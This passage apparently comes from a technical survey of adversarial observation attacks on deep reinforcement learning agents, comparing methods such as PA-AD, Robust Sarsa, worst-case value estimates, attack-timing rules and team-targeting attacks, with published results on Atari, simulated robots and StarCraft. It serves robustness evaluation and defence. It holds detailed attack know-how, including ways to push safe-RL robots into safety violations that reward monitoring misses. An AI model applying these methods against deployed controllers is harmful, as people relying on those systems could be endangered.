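The agents' training may matter more. Of the 28 agents, 12 had trained against a PPO adversary of the same design as the new one, and RS won on four of them, compared with one of the other 16. An agent trained this way will have learned to cope with the perturbations that PPO adversaries usually find, and a new PPO adversary is likely to find the same ones. Zhang and colleagues also kept the new adversary's learning rates close to those of the adversary used in training, which would make the two more alike. RS searches for perturbations differently, so it may find weaknesses that this training left in place.

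In principle, an attacker could combine the two approaches. The attacker would train a clean value function, attack with it, record new episodes under that attack, and train Robust Sarsa again on those episodes to estimate Q_ν for the first attack. Minimising this estimate gives a second attack, and the attacker can then repeat the process. Each round is a step of policy iteration, but the attacker still gets the direction of each perturbation from the policy's gradient. Every round requires new episodes recorded under the latest attack.

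### PA-AD: choosing the action, then the observation

Sun and colleagues reduce the difficulty by splitting the attack in two. A false observation harms the agent only through the action it triggers, so the attacker can learn which change of action is best, then use gradients to search for an observation that triggers it. In their method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), the "director" is a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the change of action, and the "actor" is the gradient search.

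For a robot with continuous actions, one step goes as follows:

1. The director receives the true state s and outputs a target action â.
2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation ŝ that brings π(ŝ) as close to â as possible.
3. The agent acts on ŝ and receives r, and the director receives −r.
4. After a batch of steps, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director.

The director needs no information about which actions the attacker can trigger. Suppose it selects a target of 6° to the right for the car in the earlier example, but the closest steering angle that any permitted reading can produce is 2°. The car steers 2° and hits the wall, so the director learns a high value for the 6° target in this state. Its value estimates therefore account for the perturbation limit as well as the later attacks.

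If the agent chooses deterministically from a short list of actions, the director picks one of them, and the actor looks for the observation that puts that action's score furthest above the next best. If the agent samples from the list instead, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as "more Left, less Fire", and the actor shifts them as far that way as the limit allows.

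Like the cruder maximal action difference attack, this one pushes as far as possible, but here a theorem by Sun and colleagues supports doing so. Suppose the attacker moves the action probabilities in one state along a straight line away from their normal values. The policy's value in that state is then a ratio of two linear functions of the distance moved, so it either only rises or only falls as the distance grows. If a push in some direction does any harm, the longest permitted push in that direction does the most. The director therefore only has to learn the direction.

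PA-AD is provably an optimal attack when the best possible director is paired with the actor. The proof assumes that the actor solves its search exactly, which a gradient search on a neural network may not do. The actor also needs the policy's weights, so PA-AD lacks the advantage of a black-box attack.

### PA-AD on Atari games

The saving is greatest when observations are images, because the director only chooses among the game's actions while the learned adversary has to output a whole image of perturbations. Sun and colleagues trained both for the same number of steps, then tested each attack over 1,000 episodes. These are five of their seven games for DQN agents:

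| Game | No attack | Away from best action | Towards lowest-Q action | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The learned adversary did about as well as random noise in all seven games and in six more tests on agents trained with another algorithm, A2C. It had the right objective but learned almost nothing in the time allowed. PA-AD gave the lowest reward in all 13 tests, although its lead in Seaquest could be due to chance. The next best attack there was a refinement of the one that steers the agent away from its best action.

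The two middle columns show how little a clean value estimate can be worth. Steering the agent away from its best action uses no comparison of the alternatives, yet it did more damage than aiming for the action with the lowest Q in six of the seven DQN games. RoadRunner is the exception. The perturbation limits probably explain much of this. For the DQN agents they range from about a twentieth to a quarter of one brightness level, so the worst action will often be out of reach, and an attack that insists on it achieves nothing. The director learns from experience which requests succeed. (Ordinary image files can't store differences this small. An attacker would have to alter the numbers after the software has converted the image.)

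Planning ahead matters less when the perturbation limit is large, because the attacker can cause nearly any action at every step and gains little from choosing carefully. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared PA-AD with the untargeted PGD attack under a limit of three full brightness levels. Against ordinary DQN agents, PGD was slightly stronger in all four games. In BankHeist, for example, it reduced the score from 1,308 to 0, while PA-AD reduced it to 102. Against an agent trained to resist perturbations, PA-AD was stronger, leaving a BankHeist score of 489 compared with 1,176 under PGD.

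### PA-AD on simulated robots

On the four ordinary PPO agents, PA-AD reduced the reward to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d, −356 on HalfCheetah and −2,580 on Ant. These rewards are all lower than under RS, and lower than under the learned adversary except on HalfCheetah, where the learned adversary reduced the reward to −660, lower by more than five standard errors.

Agents trained to withstand attacks are a harder test. The first four agents below trained against the learned adversary, with a memory and a penalty like SA-PPO's, and the other four trained against PA-AD.

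| Robot | Trained against | No attack | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | learned adversary | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | learned adversary | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | learned adversary | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant | learned adversary | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Hopper | PA-AD | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
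| Walker2d | PA-AD | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | PA-AD | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The second and third rows show two of the five agents on which RS had beaten the learned adversary. PA-AD reduced both agents' rewards far below what either RS or the learned adversary had reached. PPO had therefore missed much more damaging attacks, and the clean value had not been the better guide after all.

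The fourth row shows that an evaluation can overestimate an agent's worst-case reward even after testing many attacks. The Ant agent appeared to keep about 70% of its reward in the worst case after tests with more than a hundred learned adversaries and 30 RS value functions, but it kept 4% under PA-AD.

The fifth row shows the opposite failure, in a Hopper agent trained against PA-AD. The agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. This fits the explanation above for the agents that resisted the learned adversary, which is that training against one kind of attacker protects best against that kind.

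Liang and colleagues also report results for two more agents per robot, trained with defences that use no attacker. Of the three attacks, PA-AD produced the lowest reward for 21 of the 24 agents, the learned adversary for the other three, and RS for none. An evaluator with enough computing time should run both PA-AD and the learned adversary, since neither always finds the lowest reward.

Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD takes less time than the learned adversary and is less sensitive to its settings. But Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries of each kind per agent and reported the worst result. RS requires less computation than either method.

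### A worst-case value from ordinary recordings

Liang and colleagues estimate the worst-case value without training any attacker. They built the method for defence, so that an agent could learn to avoid states where an attack would be disastrous, but an attacker wants the same quantity.

The idea is a small change to the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′,·). Let A_adv(s′) be the set of actions that some permitted observation in s′ would make the agent take. A minimum over this set replaces the maximum over all actions:

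r + γ min Q(s′,·) over the actions in A_adv(s′)

This worst-attack target assumes that the agent's next action will be the worst the attacker can arrange. The estimates for s′, s″ and every later state make the same assumption, so the estimated value is for an attack that never stops. In the trap example, the minimum at M is 0, so one update lowers the value of moving there from 8.1 to 0.

Liang and colleagues prove that this update, like the one for W, is a contraction. For a deterministic policy, its fixed point is the exact action value under the most damaging attacker. The minimum of this value over A_adv(s) is the worst-case value W(s).

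The target uses an attacker's choice in place of the recorded next action a′, so the recordings can come from episodes without any attack, including old ones made by earlier versions of the policy. The learned adversary and PA-AD, by contrast, both need new attacked episodes whenever the policy changes.

Finding A_adv(s′) is difficult because no one can check every observation. For robots, Liang and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the policy's action over all of B(s′), using the kind of convex relaxation that Robust Sarsa applies to its Q network. These bounds define a box of actions, and they run 50 steps of gradient search to find the action in it with the lowest Q. For DQN agents, they list the possible actions much as the greedy worst-case test does. Unlike that test, their method includes the minimum in the value itself, so the estimate can account for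 a trap several steps away.

### When the estimate is a lower bound

A box of this kind contains every action that the attacker can trigger, and usually some that it can't. Minimizing over the box therefore gives a value at or below the true worst case, which is why Liang and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. An agent with a high estimate would be safe from every permitted attack.

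The guarantee depends on three conditions, and none is certain to hold for a trained network. The box must contain every action the attacker can trigger. The search must find the lowest value in the box, but a gradient search may stop too early and return a value that is too high. The Q network must satisfy the update equation exactly in every state, not just approximately in the states it was trained on.

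Even the first condition may not hold. Liang and colleagues' pseudocode computes the box with a relaxation, but their experimental settings list projected gradient descent as the method for the policy bounds. Gradient descent finds actions that the attacker can trigger but may miss more extreme ones, so the resulting box can be too small. If the experiments used such a box, the estimates are not guaranteed to err in one particular direction.

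A box that is too large causes a different problem, because it includes actions that no attacker can trigger. Suppose a robot has two motors, and every permitted observation that raises the torque of one lowers the torque of the other equally. The actions an attacker can trigger then lie on a diagonal line. The bounds on each motor are correct, but the box they form is the whole square around that line, including the corner where both motors run at full power. If running both at full power throws the robot off a ledge, the estimate includes a fall that no attacker can cause.

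These errors accumulate because every step takes a new minimum. If the extra actions lower the minimum by at most e in each state, the final estimate may be too low by γe/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.99, this is 99e. An error of one point per step could remove nearly all the estimated value of an agent that earns one point per step.

### The estimate against measured reward

Liang and colleagues compared their estimate with the reward that agents earned under the PA-AD attack on Walker2d and Ant, at successive points in training. The estimate and the measured reward follow the same trend, with both rising for their agent. The magnitudes of the two can't be compared, because training rescales rewards and the network learns values on that scale.

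The comparison supports using the estimate to rank policies, but it can't establish how tight the estimate is or whether it lies below the true worst-case return. A proper check of the bound would put the estimate and the return under attack on the same scale, use discounted returns for both, and look for any attack that drives the return below the estimate. The return under PA-AD is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, since a stronger attack may exist.

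Indirect evidence suggests that the estimate carries useful information. Liang and colleagues trained agents to raise it, and on all four robots these agents earned more reward under PA-AD than agents trained against PA-AD itself. On Walker2d, for example, they earned 2,722 compared with 2,248. The difference on Hopper is small enough to be chance. The training also penalises changes of action, which could explain the gain by itself, but Liang and colleagues report that on Hopper, agents trained without this penalty still outperformed adversary-trained ones.

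### Turning the estimate into an attack

An attacker could train such a network on a finished policy and use it in the corrected critic attack, searching for the ŝ with the lowest worst-attack Q(s, π(ŝ)). This attack would aim for traps, unlike RS, and would need no attacked episodes, unlike the learned adversary. Liang and colleagues did not try it; they attacked their agents with existing methods.

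The worst-attack target would suffer more than Robust Sarsa from the fact that recordings of a finished agent contain little information about actions it doesn't normally take. Robust Sarsa uses value estimates for such actions only when the attack begins, whereas the worst-attack target uses them in every update and always takes the lowest. If the network's estimate is falsely low somewhere in the box, the minimum will select it, and the update will pass the error on to earlier states. Q-learning is known for the opposite error, since its maximum selects actions whose values the network overestimates.

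The recordings also lack the states that an attack would lead to. An Ant robot that walks normally is never recorded travelling backwards, so the network must extrapolate to those states. Liang and colleagues use the method during training, when the agent explores and often fails, which supplies some of the missing data. Random actions in a simulator could help, as they could with Robust Sarsa, and Robust Sarsa's smoothness penalty might help too.

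### Attackers limited by a noise distribution

The methods so far assume that the attacker may use any observation in B(s) equally freely. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, replace the hard limit with a distribution p(ŝ|s) of the noise one would expect anyway, such as Gaussian sensor error. The attacker minimises the agent's expected action value plus α times a measure of how far its own choices depart from p. When that measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best attacker shows each observation with a probability proportional to

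p(ŝ|s) exp(−Q(s, π(ŝ))/α)

When α is small, the attacker almost always picks the worst observation. As α grows, the attack approaches ordinary noise. This distribution cannot be computed for continuous observations, so Nakanishi and colleagues draw N candidates from p and choose one at random with weights exp(−Q/α).

For example, three equally likely readings might make the car drive straight, swerve left or hit the wall, with values of 100, 97 and 0. The attacker chooses the reading that leads to the wall more than 99.9% of the time at α = 10 and 57% of the time at α = 100.

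Their second attack is simpler. With a fixed probability it runs a gradient search for the observation with the lowest Q, and otherwise it adds uniform noise.

Nakanishi and colleagues use the clean Q for both attacks, although they note that the value under attack would make a stronger attacker. Their reason is practical: an attacker can't easily know whether the agent's training took account of attacks, and so which kind of value its critic holds. For training robust agents, they do learn a value under attack. The minimum in the worst-attack target becomes a soft minimum:

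−α log E[exp(−V(s′,ŝ)/α)]

where V(s′,ŝ) is the value of being in s′ and acting on ŝ, and the average runs over observations drawn from p. (Their training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards randomness in the agent's actions, and V includes that bonus.) Leaving the bonus aside, the soft minimum for the three readings above is about 11 at α = 10 and 54 at α = 100, compared with a plain average of 66 and a hard minimum of 0.

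This number overstates what the agent will earn, because the soft minimum includes the attacker's penalty for departing from p. At α = 100, the attacker's choices give the car an average return of 42, and the penalty adds the other 12 points. Forecasting damage would require subtracting this penalty at this step and every later one.

Like the method of Liang and colleagues, this one learns from stored data and needs no extra episodes for the attacker. It also doesn't need to bound the policy network, because every candidate is a real observation whose action the attacker can look up. But a small random sample of candidates may miss a rare and very harmful one, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

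### A critic that takes the size of the attack as input

All these estimates hold for one perturbation limit. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adds the perturbation size, η, to the critic's inputs. The critic Q((s,a),η) estimates the return after action a in state s under attacks that depend on η. One part of the attack sets the perturbation's direction, and the other uses the critic to choose its size.

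An attack that would be harmless in an open field may make the task impossible on a narrow bridge, and an agent that always fails learns nothing. The method therefore tries to limit the attack in each state according to how much return the agent could lose there. It takes the difference between the best possible return without an attack and the best possible return under the worst attack, and tries to let the agent keep at least a fraction α of that difference. If the two returns are 100 and 20, then α = 0.3 requires an attack that still lets a well-adapted agent earn at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44.

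Computing that threshold everywhere generally does not give a valid value function, because a mixture of the clean and worst-case values usually does not satisfy the Bellman equations of any environment that an attacker could produce. The paper's solution for deep reinforcement learning is to learn the returns from experience instead. It reports that with intermediate values of α, agents become robust to a wide range of perturbation sizes, keep their normal performance, and do better than agents trained with a fixed size or with sizes drawn at random.

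These values describe an agent that adapts to the attack, but a trained policy is fixed when it is attacked. A critic with the same extra input could also help an attacker in this setting. If it were trained on a fixed policy attacked with perturbations of many sizes, it would estimate the damage each size does in each state. The attacker could then use these estimates to choose the smallest perturbation that does enough harm.

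## Value estimates for timing, safety costs and teams of agents

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can use smaller perturbations or attack at fewer steps. Some steps matter much less than others. In Pong, for example, a wrong move usually doesn't affect the agent's score while the ball is on the far side of the screen. A value estimate can help the attacker find the steps where a mistake would greatly reduce the agent's reward. It can also help the attacker to make an agent violate its safety limits, or to decide which agents in a team to deceive.

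### Attacking when the agent expects a reward

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested attack timing on a Pong agent trained with A3C, which trains a policy network and a V network together, as PPO does. Their attack perturbs a frame only when V(s), computed from the true frame, exceeds 1.4, because the agent is then supposedly close to winning a point. The attack uses V only for timing. Each perturbation is a single fast-gradient-sign step away from the agent's preferred action.

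For comparison, Kos and Song perturbed every tenth frame regardless of V. The two attacks altered similar numbers of frames per episode, 120 with the threshold on V and 125 without it. The attack with the threshold was very effective and the other was not, although they show the rewards only as curves.

The threshold may explain only part of the attack's success. V probably changes slowly, so frames above 1.4 tend to come in runs, while the blind attack always leaves nine clean frames in which the agent can correct its mistake. In another test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing one for every frame, so sustained interference matters even when the perturbation is out of date. A fairer test of the threshold would perturb equally long runs of frames at random times.

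A high V is also an imperfect sign of a critical moment. V estimates the agent's future reward, but the attacker needs to know how much of that reward a wrong action would lose. After the agent hits a shot that its opponent can't reach, V is high even though no action can lose the point. V may also be low when the agent is defending and a single mistake would lose the point.

### The gap between the best and worst action

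Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the full problem: choose at most Γ steps of an episode, and a perturbation for each, so that the agent's total reward is as low as possible. An episode of L steps allows 2^L choices of when to attack, so they use a shortcut. They attack whenever the agent strongly prefers one action to another, which they measure as

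c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions. If c(s) reaches a threshold β, they search for a small perturbation that triggers the least preferred action.

A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so they make some from its Q network with the softmax function:

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σₖ exp(Q(s,k)/T)

They set the temperature T to 1. Suppose a Pong agent can move up, stay or move down:

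| Situation | Q for up, stay, down | Probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to arrive | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Ball far away | 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 | 0.007 |

With β = 0.5, the attacker interferes only in the first situation. Lin and colleagues show the same contrast in a real game. A perturbation at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while one at step 25 had no effect on the reward.

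The experiments used DQN and A3C agents on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. That was the lowest rate that sufficed among the values of the threshold β tested, so an attacker would first have to find a good β for each agent.

The gap depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were 100 times as large, the Q values for the distant ball would be 102, 101 and 100, and the gap would rise from 0.007 to 0.58. The attacker would then interfere when the ball is distant too, although the game itself would be the same.

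For A3C agents, the gap measures how sure the agent is of its action and contains no value estimate, so it may be large even when the action hardly matters. Duplicate actions can also distort the gap. Kos and Song point out that Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects, so an agent certain that it should move up might split its probability between two equivalent actions, which reduces the gap from 1 to 0.5.

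### When no single mistake matters

Even with exact Q values, the gap measures only the return lost by taking one wrong action and then playing normally. Suppose a Pong paddle moves one unit per step and returns the ball if it is within two units of it on arrival. The agent has lined up its paddle with three steps to go. One wrong move can't lose the point, so the gap is zero at every step. But three wrong moves in a row leave the paddle three units away, and the ball goes past. The gap becomes large only after two wrong moves, so an attacker who waits for a large gap never starts the attack.

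Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the threshold with a second DQN agent that learns when to attack. At each step it sees the game image and chooses between two actions, Attack and None. If it chooses Attack, a standard gradient method computes the perturbation. The attacker's reward is the average of two terms:

short-term = (attacks that changed the victim's action / attacks so far) − (attacks so far / steps so far)

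long-term = (R_max − R) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the victim's reward so far, and R_max and R_min are its upper and lower bounds. The short-term term favours a few successful attacks, and the long-term term favours a low score for the victim. Because the attacker's Q values include the consequences of its own later attacks, it can learn to push the paddle early. (The image doesn't show how often the attacker has already attacked, though, so the network can't know its own reward exactly.)

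Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the steps, with PGD computing the perturbations. They report the same combined score that serves as the attacker's reward:

| Game | Spread evenly | Preference gap | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Seaquest | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Boxing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

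With two other perturbation methods included, learned timing scored highest in 12 of 15 comparisons, tied in two and lost one narrowly. Only this attacker was trained on the score, which gave it an advantage over the other two attackers. The score also penalises frequent attacks heavily. An attacker that perturbs every step can't score above 0.5 even if it reduces the victim's performance to its minimum, so the evenly spread attack must have left many steps unperturbed.

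Li and colleagues give an example from Pong in which one attack perturbed 56% of the steps and left the victim with an average score of −9.4, while another perturbed 4% and left it with −11.4. They don't say which methods produced these figures, but the example shows that attacking more often doesn't guarantee more damage.

Learned timing doesn't carry over well to other games. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 on Pong, compared with 0.98 for one trained on Pong.

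### Choosing which readings to alter

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise attacks that look only one step ahead. Their method, STAR, learns the value under attack, but it attacks at every step and uses this value to decide which sensor readings to alter.

STAR uses a gradient on the victim's policy to choose the direction of the perturbation, and a second network, the mask, to mark each coordinate of the state as critical or redundant. Critical coordinates move by βε and redundant ones by (1 − β)ε, where ε is the perturbation limit. With β = 0.75, for example, a critical joint reading moves by three quarters of the limit and a redundant one by a quarter. Like the learned adversary, STAR trains a V network on attacked episodes, and it uses this network to adjust the mask. The training objective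 also discourages randomness in the perturbations and in the victim's actions.

The tests of STAR used PPO agents controlling two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 episodes per attack. STAR reduced the Aliengo robot's reward by 33.9%, compared with 28.4% for the best of eight gradient attacks, and the ANYmal robot's reward by 45.4%, compared with 38.2%. The difference is about two standard errors for Aliengo and four for ANYmal.

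None of the other attacks uses a value estimate, so the results support planning ahead over ignoring value. They can't show whether STAR is better than the learned adversary, PA-AD or an attack with learned timing.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues also derive conditions for a successful attack, but these are uninformative as printed. Both depend on the difference between the attacked and normal action probabilities, summed over all actions. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so this sum is always zero. The necessary condition therefore always holds, and the sufficient condition holds only for an attack that doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

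### Separate values for reward and safety

Some agents have to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. An attacker who minimises reward may lower it without making the agent less safe. Suppose a car earns more reward the faster it drives, but has to stay under a speed limit. If the attacker makes the car's speed reading too high, the car slows down and earns less, but drives more safely.

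Liu, Guo and colleagues address this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* with two action values for the same policy. Q_r estimates future reward and Q_c estimates future cost. Either one can guide a gradient search like the one in the corrected critic attack:

maximum-cost attack: find the ŝ in B(s) with the highest Q_c(s, π(ŝ))

maximum-reward attack: find the ŝ in B(s) with the highest Q_r(s, π(ŝ))

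An attacker can make an agent unsafe by maximising its reward. Suppose the agent follows the best policy that respects the cost limit. Any policy that earns more must break the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy, so any attack that raises the agent's reward makes it unsafe. In the example, the attacker lowers the speed reading by 1, and the car drives at 11, which earns more reward but breaks the speed limit at every step. An operator who monitors only the reward would see nothing wrong.

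The argument assumes that the agent already follows the best safe policy. If a trained agent's policy is good but not optimal, an attack might raise its reward by correcting a mistake, without causing a safety violation.

Liu and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises cost. Because the agents use PPO, they had to train Q_r and Q_c separately. In the Run tasks, a robot should move fast without crossing two boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for running round a large circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes for each of five training runs:

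| Task | No attack: reward, cost | Maximum cost: reward, cost | Maximum reward: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184.0 | 625, 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0.0 | 340, 79.0 | 359, 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 693, 65.6 | 714, 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 248, 38.6 | 296, 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24.1 | 122, 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 186, 67.4 | 232, 80.6 |

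The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in four tasks and sharply raised the cost in all four. On Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, it also caused more cost than the attack designed to increase cost directly. This may be because a safe agent rarely violates its limits, so Q_c is trained on few violations, while Q_r is trained on a reward at every step.

On Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack reduced the reward by 83%. With exact values and a successful search, this attack could not lower the expected discounted reward, just as the critic attack could not raise it under the same conditions. A drop this large suggests that Q_r was inaccurate for the actions the attack caused, or that the search failed.

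The low costs on Drone-Circle may also be misleading. As *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out, the cost of an episode is the violation rate per step times the number of steps. A robot that breaks the limit on half its steps and crashes after 40 steps therefore has a lower cost (20) than one that breaks it on a tenth of 500 steps (50). Evaluators should report the violation rate and how often episodes end early, as well as the total cost.

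The same 2026 paper describes an attack for someone who has neither the policy's weights nor its critics. The attacker learns three models from demonstrations: an imitation of the policy, a model of how observations change, and a score for how unsafe an observation is. The attacker then searches for the perturbation that triggers the action with the most unsafe predicted next observation. As in the corrected critic attack, only the imitated policy receives the false observation. Because the objective covers only one step ahead, the search can miss an action that leads to a violation later.

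An attacker can also use cost values to decide when to attack. Liu and colleagues found that the MAD attack was good at lowering reward but often failed to raise cost, perhaps because an agent that performs badly stays away from dangerous areas. On Car-Circle it was less effective than random noise. They therefore tried using MAD only when V_c(s), the expected future cost, exceeded a threshold. This raised the cost on Car-Run only to 3.7, compared with 184 for the other two attacks. On Drone-Circle, however, the cost reached 29.0, slightly more than with either of the other attacks, and the agent kept 90% of its reward.

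### Whom to attack in a team

When several agents share a reward, the attacker may be able to deceive only one or two of them at a time, and so has to choose which agents to deceive and which actions to induce. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base both choices on a joint action value, Q(s, a¹, …, aᴺ), which estimates the team's future reward from the state and the actions of all N agents.

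The victims are teams trained with VDN or QMIX. Both methods learn a value for each agent's action and combine these into a joint value. VDN adds them up, while QMIX uses a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. The trained agents don't need the joint value to act, and it may be a poor guide for an attacker because its training assumes that every agent chooses its best action.

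A sum also can't represent some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two guards protect a gate, and the team's value is 10 if at least one stays and 0 if both leave. A sum that is correct when both stay and when either one leaves alone must also give 10 when both leave, so an attacker relying on it would see no reason to lure both away.

Zhou and Liu's method, RTCA, trains a new joint value and uses it as follows:

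1. Run the finished team with occasional random actions, and train a Q network by Sarsa on the global state and all the agents' actions.
2. At each step of the attack, search for the M agents and replacement actions that give the lowest Q while the other agents act normally.
3. For each chosen agent, take one gradient step on its observation, towards the replacement action and away from its normal one.
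4. Show the chosen agents these observations and the others their true ones. Choose again at the next step.

The random actions in step 1 supply the evidence about mistakes that recordings of a finished policy usually lack. (The published loss adds up the temporal-difference errors without squaring them, which is presumably a misprint, since training could lower such a loss indefinitely.)

For step 2, Zhou and Liu use differential evolution, which needs no gradients. The search starts with 400 random candidates, each a list of victims and their actions. It makes new candidates by adding half the difference between two existing ones to a third, mixes them with the old ones, and keeps those with a lower Q.

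With few victims, the attacker could simply evaluate every combination of victims and actions. If each of eight agents has 14 actions, there are only 112 ways to choose one agent and its action, and 5,488 ways to choose two agents and their actions. With four victims there are about 2.7 million combinations, and a heuristic search becomes useful.

### Results in StarCraft battles

Zhou and Liu tested RTCA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with 32 episodes per attack. Stalkers and zealots are two types of soldier. These are some of the team's win rates when the attacker deceives one agent at a time:

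| Team | No attack | PGD | Learned adversary | PA-AD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines, QMIX | 97% | 87% | 97% | 77% | 84% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots, VDN | 90% | 45% | 94% | 48% | 52% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots, QMIX | 90% | 61% | 84% | 65% | 32% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots, VDN | 84% | 23% | 77% | 52% | 6% |
| 3 stalkers and 6 zealots, QMIX | 90% | 55% | 94% | 48% | 35% |

RTCA gave the lowest win rate in seven of the 14 settings with one or two victims, tied for the lowest in four and was beaten in three. It was weakest where the choice of victim mattered least, as among the eight identical marines, or where the team was poorly trained. One episode changes the win rate by about three percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

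The comparison favours RTCA because the other attacks chose their victims at random at every step. The learned adversary and PA-AD had also trained to deceive the whole team, but in the comparison they could deceive only one or two agents. Zhou and Liu don't test a gradient attack on RTCA's chosen victims, so it is unclear how much of RTCA's advantage comes from its choice of victims and how much from its choice of actions.

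They do test the value function separately, by running the same search with the joint value left over from training. With one victim, the leftover value reduced the win rate of the VDN team of three stalkers and five zealots to 42%, while the Sarsa value reduced it to 6%. The difference was smaller for the QMIX team on the same map, at 48% with the leftover value and 32% with the Sarsa value. For the QMIX team of eight marines, the leftover value did better. VDN's value has a more restrictive form than QMIX's, so an attacker plausibly gains more by replacing it.

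A joint value learned from one team can also be effective for attacking another. With the eight marines, an attack using the Sarsa value learned from the QMIX team reduced the VDN team's win rate to 29%, while an attack using the value learned from the VDN team itself reduced it only to 68%. An attacker may therefore do better by training several value functions and testing each, as with Robust Sarsa.

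RTCA's advantage disappeared when the attacker could deceive all eight agents on the map with three stalkers and five zealots. Both attacks then reduced the win rate to zero, but PA-AD left the teams with less reward than RTCA did (8.3 compared with 9.1 for the QMIX team, and 4.9 compared with 6.0 for the VDN team). When every agent is attacked, RTCA can no longer gain by choosing whom to attack, and its joint value still assumes that the attack stops after one step. PA-AD learned its values on this same task, under continued attack.

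## How accurate the estimates are, and what a failed attack shows

When Zhou and Liu attacked one StarCraft team using two different value functions, the team won 42% of its battles under one attack and 6% under the other. An evaluator who had only the weaker value function would have thought the team much more robust than it was. An attack can fail because the agent is robust, because the value estimate is wrong, or because the search never reaches the harmful observation, and an evaluator can't tell which from the agent's score under attack.

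### Errors of level, ranking and slope

Suppose an agent has three actions, the attacker can trigger any of them, and two critics estimate their values:

| Action | True value | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Straight | 97 | 147 | 92 |
| Right | 90 | 140 | 95 |

Critic A is wrong by 50 everywhere, but an attacker who minimises its estimate still triggers Right, the most harmful action. This is an error of level, which is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels out when the attacker compares two actions and doesn't affect the slope ∂Q/∂a. Critic B is never wrong by more than 5, but it has an error of ranking. It rates Straight as more harmful than Right, so the attacker triggers Straight and does 7 points less damage.

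If every estimate in a state is within e of the truth, the action with the lowest estimate is worth at most 2e more than the truly worst action. The difference can reach 2e because the estimate may be e too low for the chosen action and e too high for the worst one. For Critic B, this limit is 10.

Errors in the level of the values still matter to an attacker who uses them to forecast damage or to time the attack. Critic A predicts a return of 140 after Right, but the agent will collect 90. With such an error, a rule that attacks whenever V exceeds a fixed threshold will attack at the wrong steps. Errors in level can also cause errors in ranking. The critic learns the value of an action from the value of the state it leads to, so if it overestimates one next state by 20 and estimates another correctly, it will misjudge the difference between the two actions by nearly 20.

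In continuous control, the attacker follows the slope of Q, and a critic can estimate values almost perfectly while getting the slope wrong. Take a true value of 100 − 50a and an estimate of

100 − 50a + 0.1 sin(1000a)

The estimate is never off by more than 0.1, but its slope is −50 + 100 cos(1000a). At a = 0 the slope is +50, so a gradient search that starts there first moves in the direction that helps the agent. The slope has the wrong sign at about a third of all actions. Comparing two actions further apart avoids the problem. Between a = 0 and a = 0.05, the estimate falls by 2.53 and the true value by 2.5.

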